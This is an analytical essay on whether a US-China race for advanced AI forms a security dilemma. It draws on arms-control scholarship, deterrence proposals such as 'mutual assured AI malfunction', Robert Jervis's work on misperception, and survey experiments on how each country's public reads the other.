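Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. Their answer, which Katzke and Futerman summarise, depends on two properties. The first is distinguishability, a term they take from Jervis and use for how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart. The second is integration, or how widely the technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces. When civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to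 be sure that nobody is cheating. If the technology is also widespread, a close inspection reveals many other secrets, so a state may prefer an arms race to being inspected.

Nuclear power is also dual use, but it occupies a small and separate part of the economy. An inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated into the economy. Checking a promise about AI models would probably mean examining the training data, the algorithms and how a government or company uses them. A rival could exploit that knowledge in war or business.

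They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. Warships have traditionally needed crew quarters, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship. With small adjustments, a fleet of drones that monitors crops could scout a battlefield.

States can sometimes restore a blurred distinction between military and civilian technology. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and the rockets that launch satellites were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept launching from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a "cartel" to create a similar distinction deliberately. Military AI might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks.

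Watermarks could ease worries about AI inside particular weapons, but they would do less about a general lead in AI. A watermark on one model does not prove that an unmarked one has no military use, and the rival may worry most about the large civilian model that both sides expect to be the basis for the next military systems.

Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about controlling the most advanced systems. They think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Until it succeeded, the project would also be separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could examine it without learning much else. Katzke and Futerman concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing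 power.

A bigger difficulty is telling what a data centre is for. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the collection, doubts that visible signs alone could show whether computing power serves a civilian or a military purpose. Private companies already build enormous data centres to train and run commercial models, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary commercial expansion. Brundage thinks inspections and a careful accounting of chips could make an agreement verifiable, but both need the other government's cooperation.

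Kot's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that distinguishability, or how easily other states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones, depends on a country's political economy as well as on the technology. The uses are harder to tell apart where the state can easily make private companies serve its purposes, because a civilian product may then end up with the army whatever its maker intended. They are also harder to tell apart where civilian and military industry depend heavily on each other. Other governments could therefore see the same chip as harmless in one country and alarming in another.

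Kot tested this on American export controls against China since the 1990s. For much of that time, Washington tried to allow sales for civilian use and block those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military, which worked only if officials could tell the two apart. In Kot's account, Xi Jinping's policy of drawing different parts of Chinese society into national security made them much harder to tell apart, and Washington moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot also found that between 2019 and 2025 the number of Chinese organisations increased on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Kot links the tighter restrictions to a growing belief in Washington that Chinese firms had ties to the army.

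A longer list is not strong evidence by itself, because it would also have grown if Washington had first become more hostile to China and then looked for military ties. Kot recognises this and suggests that later research control for how threatening China already seemed. The thesis rests on a single case, and Kot warns that it risks drawing too sharp a contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism.

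The contrast looks too sharp when seen from Beijing. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret government environment so that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons could assess its risks. This was safety work, but an outsider would have to take that on trust. Kot examined how Americans see Chinese companies, and the theory would be more convincing with evidence that Chinese officials judge American companies the same way.

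### What could the rival do about it?

A rival that fears falling behind can try to catch up, steal the leader's work, sabotage it or attack.

The mildest response to a lead is to catch up. The leader would then lose its advantage but might be no worse off than before it started, as with the British and German warships in Glaser's argument. Unlike with warships, though, a builder who hurries may lose control of the AI it builds. Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to neglect safety and security. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

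A state that steals a rival's model weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its weights safe from a determined state. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Strict security might drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work in a few guarded places would make the project easier to bomb.

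This leads to the trap in Katzke and Futerman's title. The leader gains little by racing if its rival can steal its work, but a rival that can't steal it may attack before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very difficult for a project of that size. Or China might believe it could win, which implies a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

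In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disable the project, by secretly corrupting the training of its models if possible and by physical attack if necessary. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists data centres and their power supplies among the likely targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed that the great powers were already more or less deterred in this way, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

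Mazarr and two RAND colleagues thought the threat of attack would not work. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to strike, because AI progress has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, and spies are unlikely to provide evidence strong enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

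Mazarr's most serious objection is that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers were relatively safe because neither could gain by striking first. Under the proposal, each would have to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that the task is to make the resulting threats stable. They may be right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody recommended it, but that does not show that the threat would deter anyone, and preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres would itself look hostile.

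RAND researchers also doubt that the race would lead to open war as readily as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Mueller points out that fear alone does not start a war, because leaders must also decide that attacking is a good idea. Major attacks on nuclear powers are easy to trace and obviously dangerous. China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, and Mueller thinks they could escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible leap in the rival's AI would make an attack more likely.

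The leading state might also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. A state that had just built AGI might fear that it would soon lose its lead, and attack while it still had one.

### Would both sides be better off holding back?

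Katzke and Futerman believe that these dangers make the race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side and a mutual race at 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, so a government could think its rival very likely to race and still do best by holding back.

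This result depends heavily on the value of 0 given to holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that superintelligence would put other states at its owner's mercy, which they describe as the worst outcome a state can imagine. If holding back alone were worth −100, restraint would be the better choice only when p was above 101/109, or about 93 per cent. If a mutual race were nearly as disastrous, at −80, the threshold would fall to about 71 per cent. The most important question is how much worse it is to lose the race than for both sides to race, and nobody can reliably measure that.

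In their own example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an American superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally catastrophic, it will build, despite the risk to everyone. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so inspections would not have to be perfect to be useful.

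Other models lead to different conclusions. A study described in RAND's newsletter found that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it expected the other to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared dangers to the model, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe in those dangers. Leaders who expect a safe and decisive victory have a reason to race even if they trust the other side.

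### Where AI fits in Jervis's four worlds

Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors will make them easier to hit. He also expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible. If he is right, and Vaynman and Volpe are right that military and civilian AI look alike, AI fits the milder form of the security dilemma that Jervis thought typical of history, and neither country would need to respond quickly.

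Mazarr says that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe AI capabilities generally favour attack. Since one use of AI is also hard to tell from another, this would put AI in the doubly dangerous world. Katzke and Futerman's position fits a third world. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner an overwhelming advantage, but they think others could see the project coming and would have time to reach an agreement or to attack.

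AI may belong in more than one of these worlds. In biology, it could help an attacker invent a disease before anyone had a vaccine. Fearon is unsure whether equally good AI on both sides would favour attackers or defenders in cyber operations. He suggests that two armies with equally good hackers might become more cautious, since neither could be confident that its own systems would work.

Some defensive measures are also easy to recognise. Mueller notes that spreading out data centres or protecting them from attack adds little to a country's power to harm others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, in part by making its AI industry more resilient, instead of trying to win the race. But it also calls for new ways to counter an enemy's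 AI-enabled forces, which could be harder for China to see as harmless.

Scholars disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments can only guess at each other's progress, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leaves too little time to make systems safe. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying open, which seems unlikely if governments come to believe that the race will decide their survival.

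European leaders in 1914 acted on a mistaken belief that attack had the advantage over defence, and leaders today could make a similar mistake about AI. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. The American government would struggle to follow this advice even if it wanted to, because AI companies, which need to attract investors, have more influence than it does over what people expect from AGI.

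## How leaders read ambiguous signals: Robert Jervis's account

Leaders can misjudge a rival's aims as badly as they misjudge its weapons. Before his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis wrote two books about how governments try to infer what other governments want. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) examines the impressions that states try to give, and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines how people interpret other states' behavior and the mistakes they make.

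### Signals and indices

Jervis's 1970 book combined the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life. Jack Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* that the book's central distinction is between signals and indices. A signal is an indication of what a state intends, such as a speech or a diplomatic note, that a lying government can send as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that would require too great a sacrifice to fake, or that depends on something too basic to the state for its leaders to disguise.

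A case from the Cuban missile crisis fits the description of an index. In 1962 several Soviet ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, so their cargo had to be bulky but light. Jervis (1968) notes in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that it was unlikely to be anything but strategic missiles. He also thought that only someone already trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks would have noticed, so an index is of little use to an observer who is not looking for it.

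Evidence that seems hard to fake also becomes less reliable once the sender knows that others trust it. Germany and Japan sometimes lied to their own ambassadors, who then misled foreign governments in good faith. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes how the British cabinet greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s. The historian Robert Seton-Watson believed that even its most anti-Russian members would have felt reassured if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replied that if the British could have read the telegrams, the Russians could have used them to deceive, so the cabinet would have had no reason to believe them. Observers therefore have to judge whether evidence is hard to fake, and they can be wrong.

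Governments sometimes try to learn another leader's intentions by asking him. The United States asked Stalin what he wanted shortly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler the same question. Jervis remarked that if an academic had suggested such a direct approach, people would have taken it as proof of how little academics understand the world.

Statements that require no sacrifice can still be informative, however. In the bargaining model in Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat requires no sacrifice to make but may damage the whole relationship between two states. A government that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so a threat is some evidence that the government making it cares. The argument is weaker for reassurance, because a government that falsely claims to be peaceful does not run that risk when it speaks.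 Claims of peaceful intent are the ones that matter most in a security dilemma.

Past behaviour is hard to interpret too. After the United States left Indochina in 1975, other governments might have expected it to retreat elsewhere. But Washington was then eager to use force to free the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, because it wanted to show that it would still defend its other interests. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1983), Jervis compared this to poker. After catching a player bluffing, the others may call his next bet because they think he bluffs a lot, or believe him because they think he knows he can no longer get away with it. Jervis admitted that scholars did not know when observers would draw each conclusion.

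### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book compares two accounts of how misjudging a rival leads to war. In the deterrence model, an expansionist state underestimates how hard others will fight to stop it. Its opponents may encourage the mistake by offering compromises that it takes as signs of weakness, so the remedy is to be firm and make threats believable. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each comes to see the other as a menace and relies on threats to prevent a war. These threats confirm the other side's fears, so the remedy is to reassure the rival and look for an agreement.

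Each remedy can do harm if a government uses it on the wrong kind of rival, as Glaser's contrast between greedy and insecure states suggested. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that the choice does not always matter, since sometimes either carrots or sticks will work and sometimes neither will.

Jervis thought that supporters of the two models disagreed more about the Soviet Union than about how international politics works. Writers who saw the Cold War as a spiral, such as the psychologist Charles Osgood and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, assumed that Moscow was basically content with what it had and armed out of fear. Jervis complained that they offered little or no evidence for this. Their opponents assumed that Moscow wanted to expand. Someone who accepted that threats frighten fearful states and restrain greedy ones would still have to decide which kind of state the Soviet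 Union was before choosing a policy.

Jervis recalled in *How I Got Here* (2020) that he began with a strong bias towards deterrence. Studying perception and a wide range of historical cases gave him more sympathy for the spiral model, but he described his conclusions about the Cold War as still "fluid". He had written in *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979) that deterrence theory does not explain how a state can change its adversary's motives. A government that relies on threats alone may have to keep making them indefinitely.

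Jervis warned that a long series of hostile moves and countermoves does not by itself show that the spiral model applies. American and Japanese hostility grew throughout the 1930s, until the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Each side misread the other, but the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance.

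Historians can disagree about which model fits a case. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that Britain and France turned a trivial dispute into a great one while sincerely trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey answered that control of North America had been at stake from the beginning. He thought the fighting started small only because each side expected the other to give way quickly.

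Neither model fully explains even the world war that inspired it. Jervis thought Hitler and his opponents would have fought even if they had understood one another perfectly, because neither side would have made the concessions that peace required. Britain may have judged Germany correctly before 1914. Even if Britain had misjudged Germany, Jervis doubted that it could have let so powerful a country win another European war, whatever Germany's goals were.

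A government may never learn its rival's true aims, so Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if its best guess was wrong. These policies would combine a visible willingness to fight with reassurance and a serious offer to consider the rival's interests. This is sensible but difficult, because showing firmness may frighten a rival that the reassurance was meant to calm. Jervis acknowledged that neither governments nor academics had fully worked out how to do both.

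### Five ways to misread a rival

Jervis thought the most common error was fitting new evidence to old beliefs. He argued that Churchill, though right about Hitler, was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Germany. Each man interpreted every ambiguous German action using the theory he already held. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The early part of the route was the same for a breakout as for an invasion, so they took the ships' course as confirmation, and the attack on Norway surprised them.

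Hitler's demands were ambiguous in the same way. As long as he claimed only areas where Germans lived, he might have wanted just to unite the Germans, or his aims might have had no limits. His takeover of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 ruled out the milder explanation. Jervis suspected that people change their minds more readily when contrary evidence arrives all at once, as it did then, than when it arrives in small pieces that they can explain away one by one.

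Governments also tend to see a rival as more united and deliberate than it is. They know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own policies but see only the results of a rival's. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents represented official policy. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had been talking mainly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to a minority in favour of going ahead without it.

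A government that means no harm usually assumes that others know it. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on why Britain had to contain Germany. Thomas Sanderson, formerly the office's most senior official, replied that to a foreigner reading British newspapers the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. Few of his countrymen could imagine that others saw them this way. In 1950, as American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would not intervene to defend itself because it understood that the United States was no threat, but China did intervene.

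Jervis found the same assumption in an argument from Richard Perle, who later became an assistant secretary of defense. Perle said that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. His argument leaves out the security dilemma, because the weapons might also frighten a peaceful Soviet Union.

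Leaders who think their own aims are obvious have trouble explaining why a rival reacts badly, and tend to take the reaction as proof of hostility. American leaders were sure they had given China no reason for alarm, so they attributed its intervention in Korea to unremitting hatred of the United States. India had understood China's fears in 1950, but when Chinese troops attacked India in 1962, India considered the attack unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. Leaders are quicker to see their own influence when a rival does something they like. When the new Bolshevik government changed course after Americans had protested several of its actions, those Americans believed they had persuaded it.

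Finally, people learn too much from vivid past events. After Bismarck fought France in 1870 and 1871, he tried to preserve the peace, but for at least ten years most European statesmen thought he was planning another war. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war. Anthony Eden resigned from the British government in the 1930s over its foreign policy, and events proved him right. Jervis thought this experience probably made Eden more likely to see another Hitler in leaders he quarrelled with later, such as Nasser of Egypt. Jervis argued that Hitler's career did not change the odds that any other leader was an aggressor. Strictly, it is slight evidence of how common such leaders are, but far weaker evidence than people are likely to think because they remember him so vividly.

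Leaders learn too little from quiet events, perhaps because these attract less attention than a crisis or a new weapon. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty that restored Austria's independence, and American leaders drew few conclusions from it. Other governments may not notice when a state decides not to build a weapon or quietly withdraws troops from a neighbour.

Jervis concluded that states overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he was less sure how anyone could prove this. Scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly governments see one another. A rival's intentions may remain unclear even when historians can read all the records. And a leader who thought another country was probably aggressive was not necessarily wrong if it turned out to be peaceful, since something with a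 90 per cent chance of happening doesn't happen one time in ten.

### One computing project, two readings

Suppose the US or Chinese government announces a very large group of AI data centres in a remote region. It says they will serve science and industry, but a company that also works for the army will run them, and foreigners may not visit.

An official in the other capital who holds the deterrence model will probably see an attempt to gain AI superiority. The official will give the stated purpose little weight, because any government could easily claim it. The involvement of the army's supplier is harder to explain away, and the secrecy will look like a sign of something to hide. This official will want to build faster, tighten controls on chips and warn the rival that it cannot win. If the rival then shows a few visitors round one building, the official will dismiss the visit as propaganda,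 and if it delays construction, the official will conclude that the pressure is working.

A colleague who holds the spiral model will see a government afraid of falling behind. On this reading, the project is large because the official's own country has built large data centres, and closed because its owners fear spies and sabotage. The colleague will want to offer mutual visits and discuss limits. If the rival refuses, the colleague will conclude that it is worried about espionage, and if it gives the army a larger share of the computing power, that it is responding to the latest chip controls.

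Both officials can explain almost anything the rival does next, which should worry them. One of Jervis's remedies is to write down in advance what evidence would count against one's own view, so that surprise can serve as a warning. That would be hard to do here. Brundage doubted that visible signs alone could show what a data centre is for, and a commercial project and a military one may follow the same course for a long time, as with the ships heading for Norway.

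Both may also be wrong to look for a single purpose. A science ministry may want a research facility, while the region wants jobs, the company wants a subsidy and the army wants access. The builders may think their civilian aims are so obvious that they take the other country's new chip controls as proof that it wants to keep them weak.

### Is honest uncertainty enough?

Rationalist critics argue that reasonable people can end up in the same position without any psychological bias. Glaser argues along these lines that doubt about motives is enough to make security seekers compete. Suppose, for example, that the first of the two officials puts the chance that the rival is expansionist at 80 per cent and the second puts it at 20 per cent. They agree that there is a 90 per cent chance that an expansionist state would build such a project and a 60 per cent chance that a security seeker would.

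Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds should rise by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5. The first official's odds go from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. The second's go from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent. Both officials have reasoned correctly but still want opposite policies.

Stephen Van Evera raises a related objection in *Three Types of Spirals*. He criticises Jervis for never spelling out what a spiral consists of, and says this held back later research. He argues that some spirals begin when a state takes measures for its own security, fully aware of what it is doing. Clearing up misunderstandings would not end such a spiral, because the government that started it had not misunderstood anything.

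Jervis accepted much of the rationalist case. He criticised earlier writers for treating every strained interpretation as irrational. Someone with good grounds to believe that a state is aggressive can logically suspect its next move. Scientists also explain away results that contradict a well-supported theory, and would make little progress if they abandoned it after every anomalous result. He even allowed that leaders who overestimate hostility might do worse by correcting the habit, since trusting an enemy can do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

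But Jervis did think that people err more often by clinging to their theories than by giving them up too easily. He added in *Deterrence and Perception* that people fail to notice how much their own beliefs shape their interpretations, and so mistake many events for independent confirmation of those beliefs.

The effect can be large. Suppose the two officials start again at 80 and 20 per cent and see five further events that are equally likely whether or not the rival is expansionist. Under Bayes' rule, neither should change their estimate. If each instead reads every event as favouring their own view by 1.5 to 1, the first ends at about 97 per cent and the second at about 3 per cent. Honest uncertainty can explain their disagreement, but not why both become more certain after seeing uninformative evidence.

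Jervis's best test for separating bias from uncertainty is to look for beliefs that support the same policy but have no logical connection. Americans who wanted to ban nuclear tests tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would bring little military benefit and that a ban would improve the prospects for peace. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. The harm from fallout has no bearing on the military value of tests, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the facts favoured one side on every point. The test is less useful when one judgement about the adversary could lead to all the other beliefs. An official who thinks a rival is determined to dominate AI may reasonably conclude both that concessions would be damaging and that talks would fail.

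Jervis went further in a lecture looking back on the forty years since his second book. The abstract, in CEU's *Public lecture by Robert Jervis* (2016), says that beliefs shape perception so heavily that they can produce polarisation and undermine "standard Bayesianism", and that scholars still had no unified theory of misperception.

### Do leaders see what suits them?

In 1968 Jervis thought that leaders' expectations usually affected how they read a rival more than their wishes did. He gave the example of American officials who wanted to believe that North Vietnam was ready to negotiate but took ambiguous evidence to mean that it was not. He was sceptical of the idea, held by a different group of critics, that leaders misread a rival because the mistake is useful to them.

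By 1983 Jervis had partly changed his mind, and he said so in a footnote to *Deterrence and Perception*. His main example was the British fear in the 1930s that German bombers would destroy London at the start of a war. British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mostly because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War. They also misjudged the German air force, whose main job was to support troops on the ground.

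Jervis argued that the error lasted because it was useful. The Royal Air Force owed its independence from the army and navy to the belief that bombing could win wars. Supporters of appeasement could cite the threat to argue that war would be too destructive, while opponents could cite it to demand more British aircraft and to argue that Germany was building more than it needed for defence.

However, a belief that suited everybody is awkward evidence for this theory. If appeasers and anti-appeasers both had a motive for exaggerating the threat, that motive cannot explain why they disagreed about policy, although it helps explain why nobody checked the figures. Jervis found that the government had produced no competing estimates and used no other data, even though much of its foreign policy depended on these figures.

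Japan's decision for war in 1941 is a clearer case. Its leaders could not bear to give in to American demands, and many convinced themselves that the United States would fight only a limited war and then accept Japanese control of East Asia. They discussed the decision poorly, pushing aside the question of whether Japan could win, and Jervis took this as a sign that they believed in a limited war because they needed to.

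Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for an AI race in the American debate comes from the technology industry, which suggests a similar motive. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation benefits if officials see China's new data centres as a threat, though the officials could still be right.

The difference between the two kinds of error matters to anyone who hopes to calm a rival, because clear enough information should correct an innocent mistake but may not correct a motivated one. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that before the Crimean War, Britain saw Russia as threatening or accommodating depending on Britain's own shifting needs. If he was right, Russia could have done little to change British minds.

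A reassuring gesture may also convince a president but not the president's own intelligence agencies. Yarhi-Milo, a former student of Jervis's, argues that personal biases and organisations' interests and habits determine which evidence of intent people find credible, and expects political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country to differ.

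## What experiments, archives and war games show about misperception

Jervis chose his historical examples himself, so they show that leaders misread their rivals but not how often. None involves AI. Other researchers have since used survey experiments, government archives and war games to look for the same habits of mind.

### How Chinese and American citizens see each other

Jervis recognised that it is difficult to prove someone has misread a rival. In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek partly avoided this problem by surveying people in both countries. If most Americans think an American move is defensive and most Chinese people think it is aggressive, at least one public is wrong, even if an outsider can't tell which.

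Kertzer, Brutger and Quek used a survey experiment to look for Dean Acheson's mistake of 1950, the assumption that a rival can see that one's own moves are defensive. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that get different versions of the same questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording. The answers in both countries fitted the pattern of Acheson's mistake.

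According to a summary on Kertzer's website, the pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents. The abstract on the faculty page of the University of Hong Kong, where Quek teaches, does not include this comparison, so the difference between the countries is less certain than the pattern itself.

The result suggests that the error does not depend on secretive officials or companies lobbying for contracts, since ordinary people make it too. It does not show that either public is wrong about its rival, which may actually be aggressive.

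Mark Bell and Quek then asked how easily such beliefs change. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), they ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that, in theory, should make a rival less frightening:

- offensive weapons can sometimes be told apart from defensive ones
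- the two economies depend on each other
- nuclear weapons make war less attractive
- the other country faces the same dilemma

None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, and Bell and Quek concluded that their findings fit the more pessimistic accounts of the security dilemma. But most respondents presumably already knew that both countries have nuclear weapons, and reading about distinguishable weapons is very different from watching a rival scrap its bombers. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that reminders will calm people, but much less reason to doubt that inspections or arms limits would.

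### Does it help to imagine the other side's view?

When Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked people to imagine how the other side sees their country, people's policy preferences changed, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. Kertzer and his colleagues concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people believe the other side threatens their identity or goals.

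For example, an American who thinks hard about Beijing's position on Taiwan may realise that arms sales to the island look threatening to China, which favours restraint. But the same American may also realise how badly Beijing wants Taiwan and how much it might risk to get it, which favours more arms.

Abbe (2026) reviewed behavioural research on culture and bias for American policymakers and warned that trying to take another side's perspective can go wrong. One common error is mirror imaging, or assuming that foreigners think as you do. An American official who asks "what would I do in Beijing?" may be imagining how an American would act there, not how a Chinese official would.

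*Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reports instead that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. However, little of this effect came from weaker security-dilemma beliefs, so people may have become less willing to escalate without becoming less suspicious. Nationalism was a more consistent predictor of hawkish views, especially among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side. Perspective-taking affected policy preferences in both studies, but in opposite directions, which makes it a risky basis for a diplomatic programme.

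### What opinion surveys add

Ordinary opinion surveys can show how common a belief is, but not what causes it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, reported on a survey of elites and the public in both countries, in which most respondents were not hawkish or adversarial towards the other country. Carnegie advised both governments to build trust by explaining the intentions behind policies such as the American "rebalance" to Asia and China's military expansion. Bell and Quek's results suggest that this advice was optimistic, since telling people about reasons for calm did little to reassure them.

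Lin and Ralston (2026) argue in *The Elusive Consensus* that Americans still differ over competition with China, contrary to the conventional wisdom that they came to agree in the late 2010s that China was a competitor. If they are right, a Chinese analyst who assumes there is a single American view makes one of the errors Jervis lists, seeing a rival as more united than it is.

These surveys cover the relationship in general, not AI. Someone may think China seriously threatens Taiwan but have no opinion about why China builds data centres. General hostility could easily affect how people interpret AI projects, but neither survey measures whether it does.

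### Are leaders any different?

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and members of the public had faced the same treatment. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Many differences in their attitudes came from the kinds of people who make up each group, not from the elites' expertise. These findings weaken the objection, which critics often raise, that experiments on ordinary people reveal little about the leaders who would decide whether to sabotage a data centre.

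This makes the public experiments more relevant, though not decisive. The elites in such studies still answer hypothetical questions, and heads of government are rarely among them.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) got unusually close to real decision-makers by running an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* tested whether costly signals changed the members' estimates of a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. They did, but some members found the signals much more credible than others did. These differences followed the members' outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. A veteran politician can therefore misjudge a signal as easily as a newcomer can. The experiment measured only perceptions of resolve, though, and a rival that is determined to defend itself is not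 necessarily planning an attack.

Advisers may not catch a leader's mistakes. In three large group experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three co-authors found that groups were just as prone as individuals to the biases they studied. One was the tendency to see harmful acts as intentional, which resembles the mistake both governments made over Samoa. Giving the group a leader did not help much, and diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones. A real security council has intelligence reports and long experience, which may help, but the experiments offer little support for the idea that discussion alone removes bias.

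Public opinion may also limit what leaders can concede, even when they do not share it. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several ways for a leader to justify concessions in a territorial crisis. Most of the justifications, including an appeal to China's peaceful identity, raised approval above the baseline, but backing down in the face of American military threats lowered it. A Chinese leader who privately thought Washington was acting defensively might still find it hard to give way after a public threat.

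### What officials wrote at the time

The main advantage of archives over experiments is that officials writing to a president or prime minister have far more at stake than participants who know that nothing depends on their answers.

Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) draws on roughly 30,000 documents to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union's, and how the Reagan administration did so in the last years of the Cold War. One explanation is that governments infer a rival's intentions from its weapons. Another is that they infer them from actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops. Yarhi-Milo found more support for a third explanation, called selective attention, in which officials rely on whatever evidence their own beliefs and jobs lead them to notice.

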